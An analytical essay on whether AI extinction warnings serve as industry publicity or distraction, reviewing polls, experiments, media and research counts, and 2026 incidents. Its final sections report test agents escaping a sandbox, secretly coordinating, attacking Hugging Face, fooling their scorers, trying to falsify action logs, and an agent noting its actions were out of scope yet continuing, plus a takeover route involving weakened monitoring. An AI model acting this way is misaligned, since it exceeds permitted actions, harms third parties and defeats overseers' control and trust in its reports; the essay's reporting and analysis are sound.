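There is less evidence on the advertising argument. Participants in the May study said how powerful they thought AI was, which is close to what critics of criti-hype want to know, but the article focuses on distraction and its main results don't include those answers.

The closest thing to a direct test is a side experiment in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026). In it, 97 people in the United States answered questions before and after reading excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks from AI. One excerpt predicted that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons.

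Afterwards they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence that testing could make it safe. Their expectations about AI replacing human workers, including whether it would match doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years, barely changed. Hou and colleagues' Bayes factors showed that the answers about safety testing were about 37 times more probable if confidence had changed than if it hadn't. The answers about replacing workers were about seven times more probable if expectations had stayed the same.

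This is roughly the opposite of what an advertiser would want. The readers became no more convinced that AI could do a professional's job, and they trusted the tests that companies cite when they call their models safe somewhat less. The packet also didn't change how much they blamed developers when an AI system causes harm.

The result needs some caution, because Hou and colleagues included the packet mainly to check that a single sitting could change anyone's mind. They compared the 97 readers' answers with the same readers' earlier answers, without a control group. The questions about safety testing also differed before and after, which may explain part of the drop. The question about AI's effect on society stayed the same, and the evidence that readers' answers to it changed was far stronger.

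The main experiment by Hou and colleagues tested an idea close to Bender and Hanna's, that describing software in human terms makes it seem more capable than it is. Another 718 people read neutral articles explaining language models or recommendation systems. Half the packets used human terms, such as saying that models "think", and half avoided them. The wording made little or no difference to readers' opinions. Bender co-wrote a 2024 study that, as Hou and colleagues describe it, also found that such wording had no effect on trust in an AI system. One finding does support the critics, which is that people who read the catastrophe packet later described a chatbot in more human terms in their own writing.

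*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) offers indirect evidence, because it concerns warnings about flattery rather than extinction. In its experiment, 2,610 people used a chatbot, some of them under a banner warning that it tended to flatter users. The explicit warnings lowered trust in the chatbot by a small amount, between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations, and made people slightly less likely to want to use it again.

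*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys of 89 people who attended a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among newcomers to the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. People who choose to attend such an event are hardly typical of the public, and they can become convinced of a danger without admiring those who are creating it.

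No experiment seems to have measured whether extinction warnings make people trust AI companies more, buy more from them or invest in them. A proper test would show readers the same warning from either Dario Amodei or an academic with nothing to sell, and compare them with people who read no warning. It would also need to measure different kinds of trust separately. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) describes a survey that asked whether the creators of language models "put safety over profits" and, separately, whether an AI's creators can control all its current and future versions. A candid warning could plausibly raise trust in a company's commitment to safety and lower trust in its ability to control AI. Some participants should be investors, since Serazio and Seymour think the sales pitch is aimed largely at people with capital. The existing experiments count against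 the idea that warnings win over the general public, but neither support nor weaken the argument about investors.

### What the public and researchers fear

Americans in 2026 seem more alarmed than the 2024 experiments might suggest, though the questions differ. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll published on 30 September, found that 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Two weeks earlier, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. Both polls followed prominent warnings from people in the industry, and neither can show how much of the alarm those warnings caused.

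When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Gebru and her colleagues likewise said in 2023 that the dangers came from people and companies. But the poll result doesn't clearly show support for the priorities of AI ethics, because the first option also covers a terrorist who uses AI to make a pathogen.

A similar problem affects Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). When respondents were asked for their top two concerns, 44% picked safety and security, a category that combined cyberattacks, scams and dangerous weapons with AI threatening humanity. 35% picked the economy, including job losses, and the same share picked society, including fake content. Majorities were worried about every item on the list, which is consistent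 with Hoes and Gilardi's results.

People also have to weigh AI against other political issues. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to talk about AI risk, noted that the public broadly favours strong regulation but ranks AI low among its concerns. It argued that policy on such issues depends mostly on elites and institutions. AI's ranking has since begun to rise. In December 2025 Navigator found that only 7% of Americans put AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress. By October 2026 it was 21%, about level with crime and taxes but far behind the cost of living at 61%. Public attention to AI as a whole therefore tripled in a year full of extinction warnings. Disputes over data centres and layoffs that year mean the warnings can't explain the whole increase, but the trend is hard to reconcile with the idea that they make people lose interest.

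Opinion can also change quickly. According to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), 42% of Americans viewed AI favourably in September and 51% unfavourably. In the survey of 1–5 October, the figures were 46% and 45%.

Surveyed specialists don't divide neatly into those worried about present harms and those worried about extinction either. Hoes and Gilardi cite an older survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as human extinction. Readers could take that figure as grounds for dismissing the risk as speculation or for treating it as an emergency.

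*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to rate the severity of a list of risks and estimate the chance that each would cause catastrophic harm, which need not mean extinction, between 2025 and 2030. For at least one risk, the average estimate was above 20% if business went on as usual. The experts also considered a future in which governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The list included concerns from both communities, such as people making harmful decisions because of false beliefs, and AI developers racing each other to release unsafe systems. Gebru and the Center for AI Safety could both agree with the concern about racing.

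### Whom Americans trust with AI

In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center on 17–23 February. They asked how much confidence people had in the US government "to regulate use of AI effectively" and in US companies "to develop and use AI responsibly". Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* compares the answers with those from 2024. The figures are the percentages of people who had not too much confidence or none, and each party's column includes independents who lean towards it.

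| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government to regulate AI | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| US government to regulate AI | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| US companies to develop and use AI | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

Joe Biden was president in 2024 and Donald Trump in 2026, which probably explains most of the change in the figures on government. Distrust of companies stayed at 59% overall, but a gap between the parties appeared where there had been almost none. Democrats now have less confidence in the government than in the companies. Progressives who want the federal government to take charge of AI would be relying on an administration that most Democrats don't think will do it well.

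Companies do worse in other polls. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, Agsten and Bruine de Bruin (2026) report a University of Southern California (USC) survey of 2,980 people in October. It found that 71% didn't trust big technology companies at all to act in society's best interest over data centres, and 59% said the same of the national government. The wording may account for much of the difference from Pew. Pew's "US companies" that develop and use AI could include a local hospital or bank, which people may like better than Meta, and the USC question was only about data centres.

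Large majorities want more regulation, whichever institution a survey finds is less trusted. In the California survey, 76% said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, including 86% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans. Navigator found that 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. Quinnipiac found that 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". In the same poll, 47% wanted companies to slow down and another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that more people preferred slowing AI to stopping it.

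*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a poll of 2,140 adults conducted on 24–28 September by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. In the poll, 64% said AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Politicians have benefited little from this agreement. When asked which party would handle AI better, 23% said the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither. The political scientist Matt Levendusky, commenting on a survey done for the Annenberg Public Policy Center earlier in the year, called the lack of polarisation on AI "particularly striking" when the parties disagree about almost everything else.

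### Wanting rules from a distrusted government

In Pew's figures, Democrats support regulation most, even though they are less confident in the government than in the companies. This doesn't fit the explanation that the public supports regulation because it distrusts the companies more than the government, although many progressive critics probably do reason this way.

Perceived danger seems to matter more than trust in shaping support for AI regulation. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They asked how far people agreed "that AI requires regulation". Support was higher among people who thought AI very risky and among those who knew more about it. Trust in government, trust in technology firms and left-right ideology made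 no significant difference. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin call distrust of big technology companies a key predictor of wanting regulation, but their finding is about Americans and data centres, so both results may be right.

Lundgren and Tallberg also showed people pairs of imaginary policies and asked which they preferred. The policies varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or firms were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Putting safety first made a policy 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than putting innovation first. Having governments in charge instead of firms had only about a quarter of that effect. Americans, Britons, Germans and Chinese preferred governments, Brazilians slightly preferred firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Progressives can claim majority support in the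 United States for public rules over self-governance, but people everywhere except perhaps China clearly preferred safety to innovation.

Low confidence in the government may be a reason for wanting more regulation. Someone who tells Pew that Washington won't regulate AI effectively may mean that it will be too soft on the companies. This reading fits Pew figures from 2025, reported by Tech Brew (2025), in which 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 54% trusted the European Union, which already had an AI law. Many Democrats seem to doubt their own government rather than regulation in general.

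If perceived danger drives support for regulation, extinction warnings should increase that support. That would count against the view that companies issue these warnings to avoid regulation, and it suggests that Zuckerberg had reason to ask Musk to tone his down. It would count less against the version of the capture argument in which companies want regulation that suits them, because a frightened public may not look closely at the details. However, the link between fear and support is only a correlation, and people who already favour regulation may be quicker to see danger.

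Navigator asked Americans to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, and 48% chose independent experts outside both government and the industry. A new federal agency got 33%, AI companies got 21%, and 17% of respondents trusted nobody on the list. There may be too few such experts, because so much AI research depends on money from the technology industry.

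## Counts of news coverage, policy papers, research and funding

Hoes and Gilardi found little sign that extinction headlines distract individual readers. Institutions could still have been distracted, because their space, time and money are limited. A foundation that funds one group, for example, may have to turn another away. Several researchers have counted the records that institutions leave.

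### AlgorithmWatch's timeline

Kayser-Bril (2026), AlgorithmWatch's head of journalism, gives a timeline for the distraction argument in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. Kayser-Bril writes that policymakers used to mean proven risks when they talked about AI risks, and that American documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 never listed societal collapse among them. In September 2023, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated that year's extinction warning in a speech to the European Parliament, as Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) also report in *AI going rogue?*. Seconds later, she praised the industry's voluntary rules in the United States. Within a few months, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

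The claim about 2016 is too strong. The White House's main report on AI that year, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, mentioned the fear that superintelligent machines might drive humans extinct, but advised that such long-term concerns should have little effect on current policy. The Commission's experts argued about superintelligence in 2019 and confined it to a footnote. Officials knew of the idea but set it aside until 2023. Either the letters or ChatGPT may have changed their minds.

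The end of the timeline is also doubtful. Technology companies were lobbying for lighter duties under the AI Act before the extinction letters appeared. The text negotiators agreed on in December 2023, three months after the speech, added duties for the most powerful general-purpose models. The clearest weakening came from an amendment the Commission proposed in November 2025, with the stated aim of simplifying rules for business. According to The National Law Review (July 2026), the amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It also banned apps that make fake nude pictures of people, which are clearly a present harm.

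The Commission can now fine the makers of general-purpose models, while employers and public agencies that use high-risk software have been given more time to comply. This result roughly fits the distraction argument, so a critic could still cite it as support, although the Commission's stated reasons had nothing to do with extinction.

### The tobacco comparison

Kayser-Bril compares AI companies with American cigarette makers. In December 1953, after scientists had linked smoking to disease, cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to ask for more evidence rather than fight the findings directly. Other industries copied them. In March 2026, for example, experts for Meta and YouTube argued in court that the evidence was too weak to blame the companies' products for addiction. In Kayser-Bril's view, AI executives pursue the same end in a new way, by drawing attention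 to enormous future dangers. This makes current harms look small and makes the companies look like the only people able to control their creations. Even the nuclear industry always played down catastrophes.

The comparison fails because the two tactics affect regulators differently. Doubt protected cigarette companies because governments wanted proof of harm before acting. A warning of catastrophe gives governments a reason to act, so it protects a company only if they regulate something else or leave the matter to the company. Nuclear executives presumably understood this. Kayser-Bril treats the AI industry's departure from their practice as a cunning innovation, but it could also mean that some AI executives believe what they say.

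The evidence also differs, since historians can read the tobacco companies' internal papers, while Kayser-Bril has none from AI companies and doubts that executives agreed on the strategy in secret. The contrast with tobacco is imperfect, because AI companies also argue that the science is immature when it suits them, as Amodei did over California's bill in 2024. As a precedent for the attention-shifting tactic, Kayser-Bril cites Musk's promotion in 2013 of the hyperloop, a theoretical capsule transport system, to try to stop a high-speed rail line in California. The state still began building the line in 2015.

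### News coverage before and after ChatGPT

If extinction warnings had pushed other subjects out of the news, coverage of present harms should have shrunk after early 2023. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies of older AI coverage, most of which found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". The leading American newspapers were more careful. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek and colleagues (2026) coded 208 articles published in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal in the year before generative AI became popular. The newspapers wrote more about everyday uses and current effects than about speculative futures.

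News coverage of AI became more anxious after ChatGPT's release. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) searched articles for groups of words that evoke danger, such as "risk" and "harm". The share of articles with at least one such group rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and the share with the language of warning roughly tripled. They also noticed more references to "AI risks" and "AI dangers" without explanation. Extinction warnings may account for some of these increases, but reporters who mention AI's risks could equally mean deepfakes.

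*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers 31,252 articles that news sites in six countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. A language model listed the negative effects of AI in each article and assigned each effect to one of seven categories. It found 36,793 effects in 12,385 articles, and its categories closely matched the researchers' own on a sample of 300. The table gives the percentage of these American articles that covered each kind of harm. One article can cover several kinds. The left and right columns use ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check.

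| Harm | All US outlets | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 37.3% | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Malicious use | 31.1% | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2% | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 19.5% | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Extinction falls mainly under another category, AI failures and limitations, which 20.0% of the American articles covered. That category also includes chatbots with weak safeguards, so probably far fewer than a fifth of the articles mentioned extinction.

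Left-wing and right-wing outlets often covered different problems under the same category of harm. Left-wing outlets' stories about discrimination described mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour and police who wrongly arrested a heavily pregnant woman after a facial-recognition match, while right-wing outlets complained that chatbots were biased against conservatives. When they covered AI failures, left-wing outlets wrote about software that works badly and right-wing outlets wrote about machines wiping out humanity. Allaham and colleagues support this last contrast with examples rather than counts. If this contrast holds, progressive news sites mostly gave readers the coverage that progressive critics ask for. The sample leaves out much of the paywalled press because the researchers could download only 17.5% of the articles they had identified.

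A broader analysis of news from 27 countries counted existential risks separately, and they ranked fifth of six categories, behind societal, legal, content-safety and cognitive risks and ahead of environmental ones. But a story can evoke extinction without being about it. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of three newspapers in which comparisons of AI to nuclear weapons or climate impacts were a common theme.

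Some of the negative tone in news coverage of AI has little to do with AI. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used two language models to extract the moral of 8,924 articles about AI and 4,000 about other subjects. The articles came from 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East, and were published between January 2022 and September 2024. North American articles about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely than those from the other regions to carry a cautionary moral. The gap shrank to 5.0 points when Piper and Pearman controlled for how negative each article was. North American outlets were less negative about AI (33.1% of articles) than about other subjects (40.8%). The words that distinguished their AI coverage included "exploitation", "greed" and "bias", which are closer to Gebru's criticisms of AI than to the Center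 for AI Safety's warnings about extinction.

These counts make it hard to believe that extinction dominated the news before the autumn of 2024. They can't show whether present harms would have had more space without the extinction coverage, and they stop well before the warnings of 2026. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has more recent figures from tracking media reports of AI incidents. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) groups these reports into 14 themes, some of which have gained share while others have lost it. On the tracker's website, the OECD notes that incidents seem to be getting more attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The falling share could mean that extinction warnings distracted from incidents, as a critic might argue, or that newspapers ran more stories about AI products and investment.

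### Policy papers and the literature on catastrophe

Bareis and colleagues, of the University of Fribourg and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, examined academic papers that could lend authority to extinction warnings. In September 2024 they searched two large databases of peer-reviewed work for terms such as "existential risk" and "rogue AI". They got 233 results and kept 81 after removing duplicates and papers that only touched on the subject. At least two of the three researchers read each paper and noted how it defined AI and risk, what it predicted and when, and whether it considered the money, chips and politics that AI depends on.

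They were unimpressed by the papers, many of which defined AI by comparison with humans. A considerable number linked loss of control to consciousness or something like it, usually without showing how a machine would acquire it. Calculations of probability were very common, and one paper argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Almost no papers discussed who owns the computers or what might limit their growth. One exception was Thorstad, who argued that forecasts of runaway intelligence ignore physical bottlenecks and falling research productivity.

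Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible trajectories that policymakers should prioritise. Their criticism of the papers may be fair, but it doesn't show that work on existential risk distracts from other problems. They chose the papers because they were about existential risk, so the collection can't show how much other research went unwritten. Eighty-one papers is also a small literature. They assume, without testing it, that any resources spent on one future must come from another problem. They also, oddly, credit Marc Andreessen, among others, with helping to move existential risk to the centre of policymaking, though he has funded opposition to laws on frontier AI.

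In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) write that international reports on AI safety concentrate on technical control and existential risk and largely neglect bias, while UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics deals with fairness and ignores long-term catastrophe. They exaggerate the neglect, since the *International AI Safety Report 2025* has sections on bias, privacy, jobs and the environment. If official bodies do specialise in this way, a report about extinction needn't replace one about fairness, although ministers may read only one of them.

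### Grunewald's check of 2023

In late 2023 Erich Grunewald, who worked in AI governance and leaned towards the AI-safety side, noticed that neither side was giving evidence for its view on whether talk of existential risk distracted from present harms. He looked at what had happened to work on present harms since that spring, when existential risk became prominent.

- **Laws:** President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. Members of Congress had introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference.
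- **Searches:** Google searches for most AI-ethics advocates and organisations held steady or rose. In a statistical model, a rise in searches about existential risk went with more searches for Bender and for Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League, and with fewer for "copyright" and, very slightly, "AI ethics". Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero.
- **Followers:** AI-ethics advocates seemed to gain followers on Twitter faster than before. Bender was among those whose numbers jumped.
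- **Donations:** The Ford Foundation's grants to the Algorithmic Justice League went from about $114,000 a year under a 2021 grant to about $443,000 a year under one from August 2023. Its support for Gebru's institute, DAIR, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000.

Grunewald called each piece of evidence weak. The search model allowed for general interest in AI, but Grunewald admitted that it probably missed other things that influenced both kinds of search. A few months is also too short for a foundation to change its priorities. The check did rule out a sudden collapse of interest in present harms.

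The part about laws has held up worst. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, ending both its protections against bias and its rules for frontier models. The people around Trump who made AI policy dismissed extinction warnings, so distraction by those warnings is a poor explanation for the loss. Public interest has held up better, judging by Navigator's finding that the share of Americans who rank AI among the top political issues tripled in 2026.

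### Two research communities

Researchers' time is also limited, and a computer scientist who spends a year on deceptive models can't spend it on welfare software. Roytburg and Miller used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 2,874 had only safety keywords, 2,959 had only ethics keywords and 609 had both. The two fields therefore had similar numbers of papers at the main conferences.

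The two groups seldom write together. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one group. Roytburg and Miller found that a chain of five or fewer collaborations connected 16.9% of pairs with one author from each group, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the group labels at random.

Roytburg and Miller's picture of a schism needs some qualification. Their percentages for the whole network and for each community are exactly consistent with a calculation that assigns every author to one side or the other, yet 51% of the authors with two or more papers had a mixed record. They also stress that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the communities. But the figure was still 52.9% when the community labels were shuffled, so most of that concentration does not depend on the division between safety and ethics.

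If few people move between the fields, safety research probably isn't growing mainly by drawing researchers away from ethics. The fields could still compete for students, grants and places at conferences, which co-authorship records don't cover.

Most academic safety research isn't about extinction either. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two databases on 1 November 2023, followed up the references of 11 influential papers, and ended up with 383 papers, which they sorted into eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, as when a program misclassifies a blurred picture. The second was a lack of monitoring, which includes systems whose workings nobody can inspect. The rarest was undesirable behaviour, which included papers directly about existential risk as well as work on machines that modify themselves or get their reward without doing the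 intended task.

The method favours that result. The search terms included "robust", which brings in a lot of ordinary engineering, and the review left out online forums such as LessWrong and many papers from AI companies, where people worried about extinction often publish. Some researchers may also study robustness because they fear extinction but not say so in their papers. Still, a critic who counts all spending on AI safety as money for science fiction will include a lot of work on making current software reliable.

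### Displacement or growth

Funding would be the most direct evidence, but nobody seems to have kept comparable accounts for the two fields. Vitalik Buterin's 2021 gift to the Future of Life Institute was worth about 300 times as much on paper as the two Ford grants to DAIR combined. But in November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced that they would give more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms. A large gift to one cause takes money from another only if the donor would otherwise have supported the other cause, and there is little reason to think Buterin would have given his cryptocurrency to DAIR.

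Shares can mislead here, as they do in the OECD's figures. Suppose a foundation gives $8 million a year for work on present harms and $2 million for work on existential risk, and later gives $10 million to each. The share for present harms has fallen from 80% to 50%, but the people doing that work have $2 million more. If the foundation had kept its total at $10 million and split it equally, they would have lost $3 million. Only the second case is displacement. Identifying it would require the foundation's whole budget from before and after 2023, preferably with minutes that explain the change.

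Where no budget is fixed, researchers could compare countries whose politicians took up extinction warnings with similar countries whose politicians ignored them, to see whether spending and laws on present harms developed differently. They would have to allow for other differences, such as the size of the local AI industry.

The agenda of the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 is the closest thing to a fixed budget in Grunewald's evidence. Three of the summit's four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth had to cover democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality. The organisers said that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. The summit was new, so those subjects had not lost time from an earlier agenda. A better test would be a legislative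 committee that held hearings on AI before and after 2023, for about the same number of hours in each period.

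## The incidents and resignations of 2026, read as danger and as publicity

Most of the counts of news stories and research papers end before 2026, when incidents began to accompany the warnings about AI. That year Anthropic restricted a model because of its hacking ability, OpenAI's test agents attacked another company, and Anthropic and OpenAI both found flaws in the cryptography that protects the internet. Critics tended to see such announcements as advertising, while people worried about existential risk saw them as confirmation of the danger. Much of the dispute concerns things only the companies could observe, so it matters what outsiders could check.

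### Anthropic's restricted model

In April 2026 Anthropic described Mythos, a model that was very good at finding security flaws in software. Attackers could also use this skill, so at first Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations that could use it to repair flaws. Mike Masnick, the founder of Techdirt, wrote that this was probably something between "the greatest marketing hype ever" and an appropriate level of caution. People in the industry had told him that Mythos was useful but "not magical".

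A restricted release can be good publicity, because it makes a product seem powerful and exclusive and most doubters can't try it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, made a broader objection in WIRED in November. She distinguished real safety concerns from unsubstantiated claims about extinction, and pointed out that the field of risk assessment already has rigorous standards and methods. A claim about a hacking model that met such standards would include the number of serious flaws it found, the number of false alarms and a comparison with older tools on the same software. A company that publicises only its most impressive discoveries can omit these figures.

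Still, security flaws are much easier to check than forecasts of extinction, because a programmer can usually confirm whether a reported flaw exists. The organisations with early access could therefore have caught a gross exaggeration. The informal verdict Masnick heard was favourable, though well short of awe.

In early June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to vetted companies and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, to everyone else. About a week later it shut down access to both because the Trump administration had put export controls on them. According to Techdirt, the government acted because Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had alerted it to a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards.

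If Anthropic called its models dangerous only to sell them, the plan backfired, because officials took the danger seriously enough to interrupt the sales. That doesn't prove the models were as dangerous as Anthropic implied, since the officials may have relied partly on Anthropic's own descriptions. Anthropic kept using the theme afterwards. Landymore (2026), in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, described a July commercial about asking "hard questions" about AI. In November Anthropic released new versions of both models, and organisations still had to apply for access to Mythos.

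### The attack on Hugging Face

In mid-July Hugging Face, which hosts over a million AI models, reported that an intruder had broken into its data-processing systems. According to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, the company suspected an AI agent acting on its own. On 21 July OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model were responsible. They had escaped onto the internet from an environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills.

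Accounts of the number of agents vary. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), written the day after the announcement, described a single agent. A reprint of *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Phillips, 2026) gives "12,00", which could be a misprint for 1,200 or 12,000. The best figures come from METR (2026) and Redwood Research, two AI-safety nonprofits that investigated with OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

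Each agent was a separate run of a model, and about 95% of those involved were runs of the unreleased model. Salvaggio (2026) warns in *Models Don't Go Rogue* against picturing 1,200 independent AI systems, since running one model 1,200 times may only repeat the same mistake.

Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and researcher, thinks OpenAI's own choices explain the attack better than the word "rogue" does, and he prefers the term "off leash." The company switched off the mechanisms that make its models hold back, because it wanted to measure the most they could do. It also gave them tasks that were effectively impossible and left them an indirect connection to the internet. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

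Security specialists made similar criticisms. Boyan Milanov, a former security engineer who now works at the AI Now Institute, told The New York Times in October that AI companies are responsible for failing to follow standard cybersecurity protocols. OpenAI later disclosed that the models had also reached credentials for four accounts on other services. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* quotes Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University as saying that in some of these cases "the front door was left open".

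Describing the models as "misaligned" or "rogue" may have legal consequences. A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that investigators who concentrate on the models' behaviour may overlook what OpenAI's managers decided, and so risk helping the company defend itself. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, similarly fears that self-serving hype will steer regulators toward the wrong fixes.

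They are right about responsibility, but responsibility doesn't depend on whether the agents did something their makers never intended. A zoo that leaves a cage unlocked is to blame when the tiger gets out, but the tiger is still dangerous. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, used the word "rogue" in this matter-of-fact way in a discussion published by AIhub (2026). He compared the agents to a program that damages a user's files before anyone can stop it.

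The security failures explain how the agents got out, but not why they attacked another company. Nobody had asked for the attack, although Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, told Stokel-Walker, "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Salvaggio's own essay reproduces a note in which an agent recorded that attacking external systems was "outside intended scope", then added that its peers were doing it and "We should continue." Whether or not such a note is evidence of an inner life, it shows that the system represented the limits of its instructions and went past them anyway.

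Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, found that most of the agents attacking Hugging Face were looking for ways to fool the software that scored them, rather than trying to steal answers as she had assumed. Some volunteered to risk failing their own tasks so that other agents could learn something useful. Agents also tried to falsify records of their actions, though the successful attempts she saw were small and fairly obvious.

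She wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Nathan Robinson, who publishes a left-wing magazine, asked in September what the mechanism for killing everyone would be. Cotra's account gives at least a route to losing control:

1. Agents set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company.
2. They weaken the monitoring and draw in newer, more capable models.
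3. The company hands more of its work to AI, until the agents control its operations and the development of later systems.
4. Governments and armies come to depend on those systems, which gives the agents a chance to seize power.

She thinks agents will probably be capable of the first step within about six months of the report's release in late August. The percentage is an impression, since nobody has a way to measure how close a takeover is. The incident is good evidence that agents can cooperate and conceal things, both of which the first step would require, but the case for the later steps rests on argument.

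The incident also bears on Seymour's doubt that a language model could pursue anything consistently. The agents kept up large projects for days, in a situation their developers hadn't planned, and passed work from one run to the next. But nobody was trying to stop them, because OpenAI didn't notice the attack for several days. Cotra herself says the agents weren't trying very hard to hide from humans.

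### Whether the attack was a stunt

Some people online called the affair a marketing pitch. Platformer dismissed this as ridiculous, because OpenAI had lost control of its models, the models had hacked one of its partners, and law enforcement had become involved. The order of events supports Platformer, since Hugging Face found and reported the intrusion before OpenAI said anything. Hugging Face also gave the fuller early account, and Forlini (2026) contrasted the two companies' disclosures in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

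OpenAI could still benefit from an incident it hadn't planned. In August Michael Dalton, one of its engineering leads, told a hacking conference that the incident was a "watershed moment for computer security". *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026) criticises journalists and politicians who went further and described agents forming societies or civilisations. An expert quoted by Live Science said that companies' wish to look capable "doesn't make the findings untrue", but that people should separate the technical evidence from the marketing.

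Higgins errs in the other direction by writing that the agents coordinated as OpenAI had instructed. METR found that they were meant to be isolated from one another and that OpenAI hadn't approved their message board. Higgins has a better point about the investigation's limits. OpenAI gave the outsiders more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and METR's team spent six days at its offices, as the programmer Simon Willison noted. But METR's report didn't assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, how far the security breach went or how well the company investigated it. Outsiders could therefore check much of what the agents did but little of the security that critics blame.

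Other incidents make it harder to treat this one as isolated. Constantin (2026) reports in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* that OpenAI and Britain's government safety lab disclosed further escapes on one day in August. In one case, an agent faked identities to plant malware. Anthropic and Meta also admitted that their models had escaped during tests, and METR had documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving at the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. The British lab has no model to sell, so advertising is a poor explanation for its disclosure.

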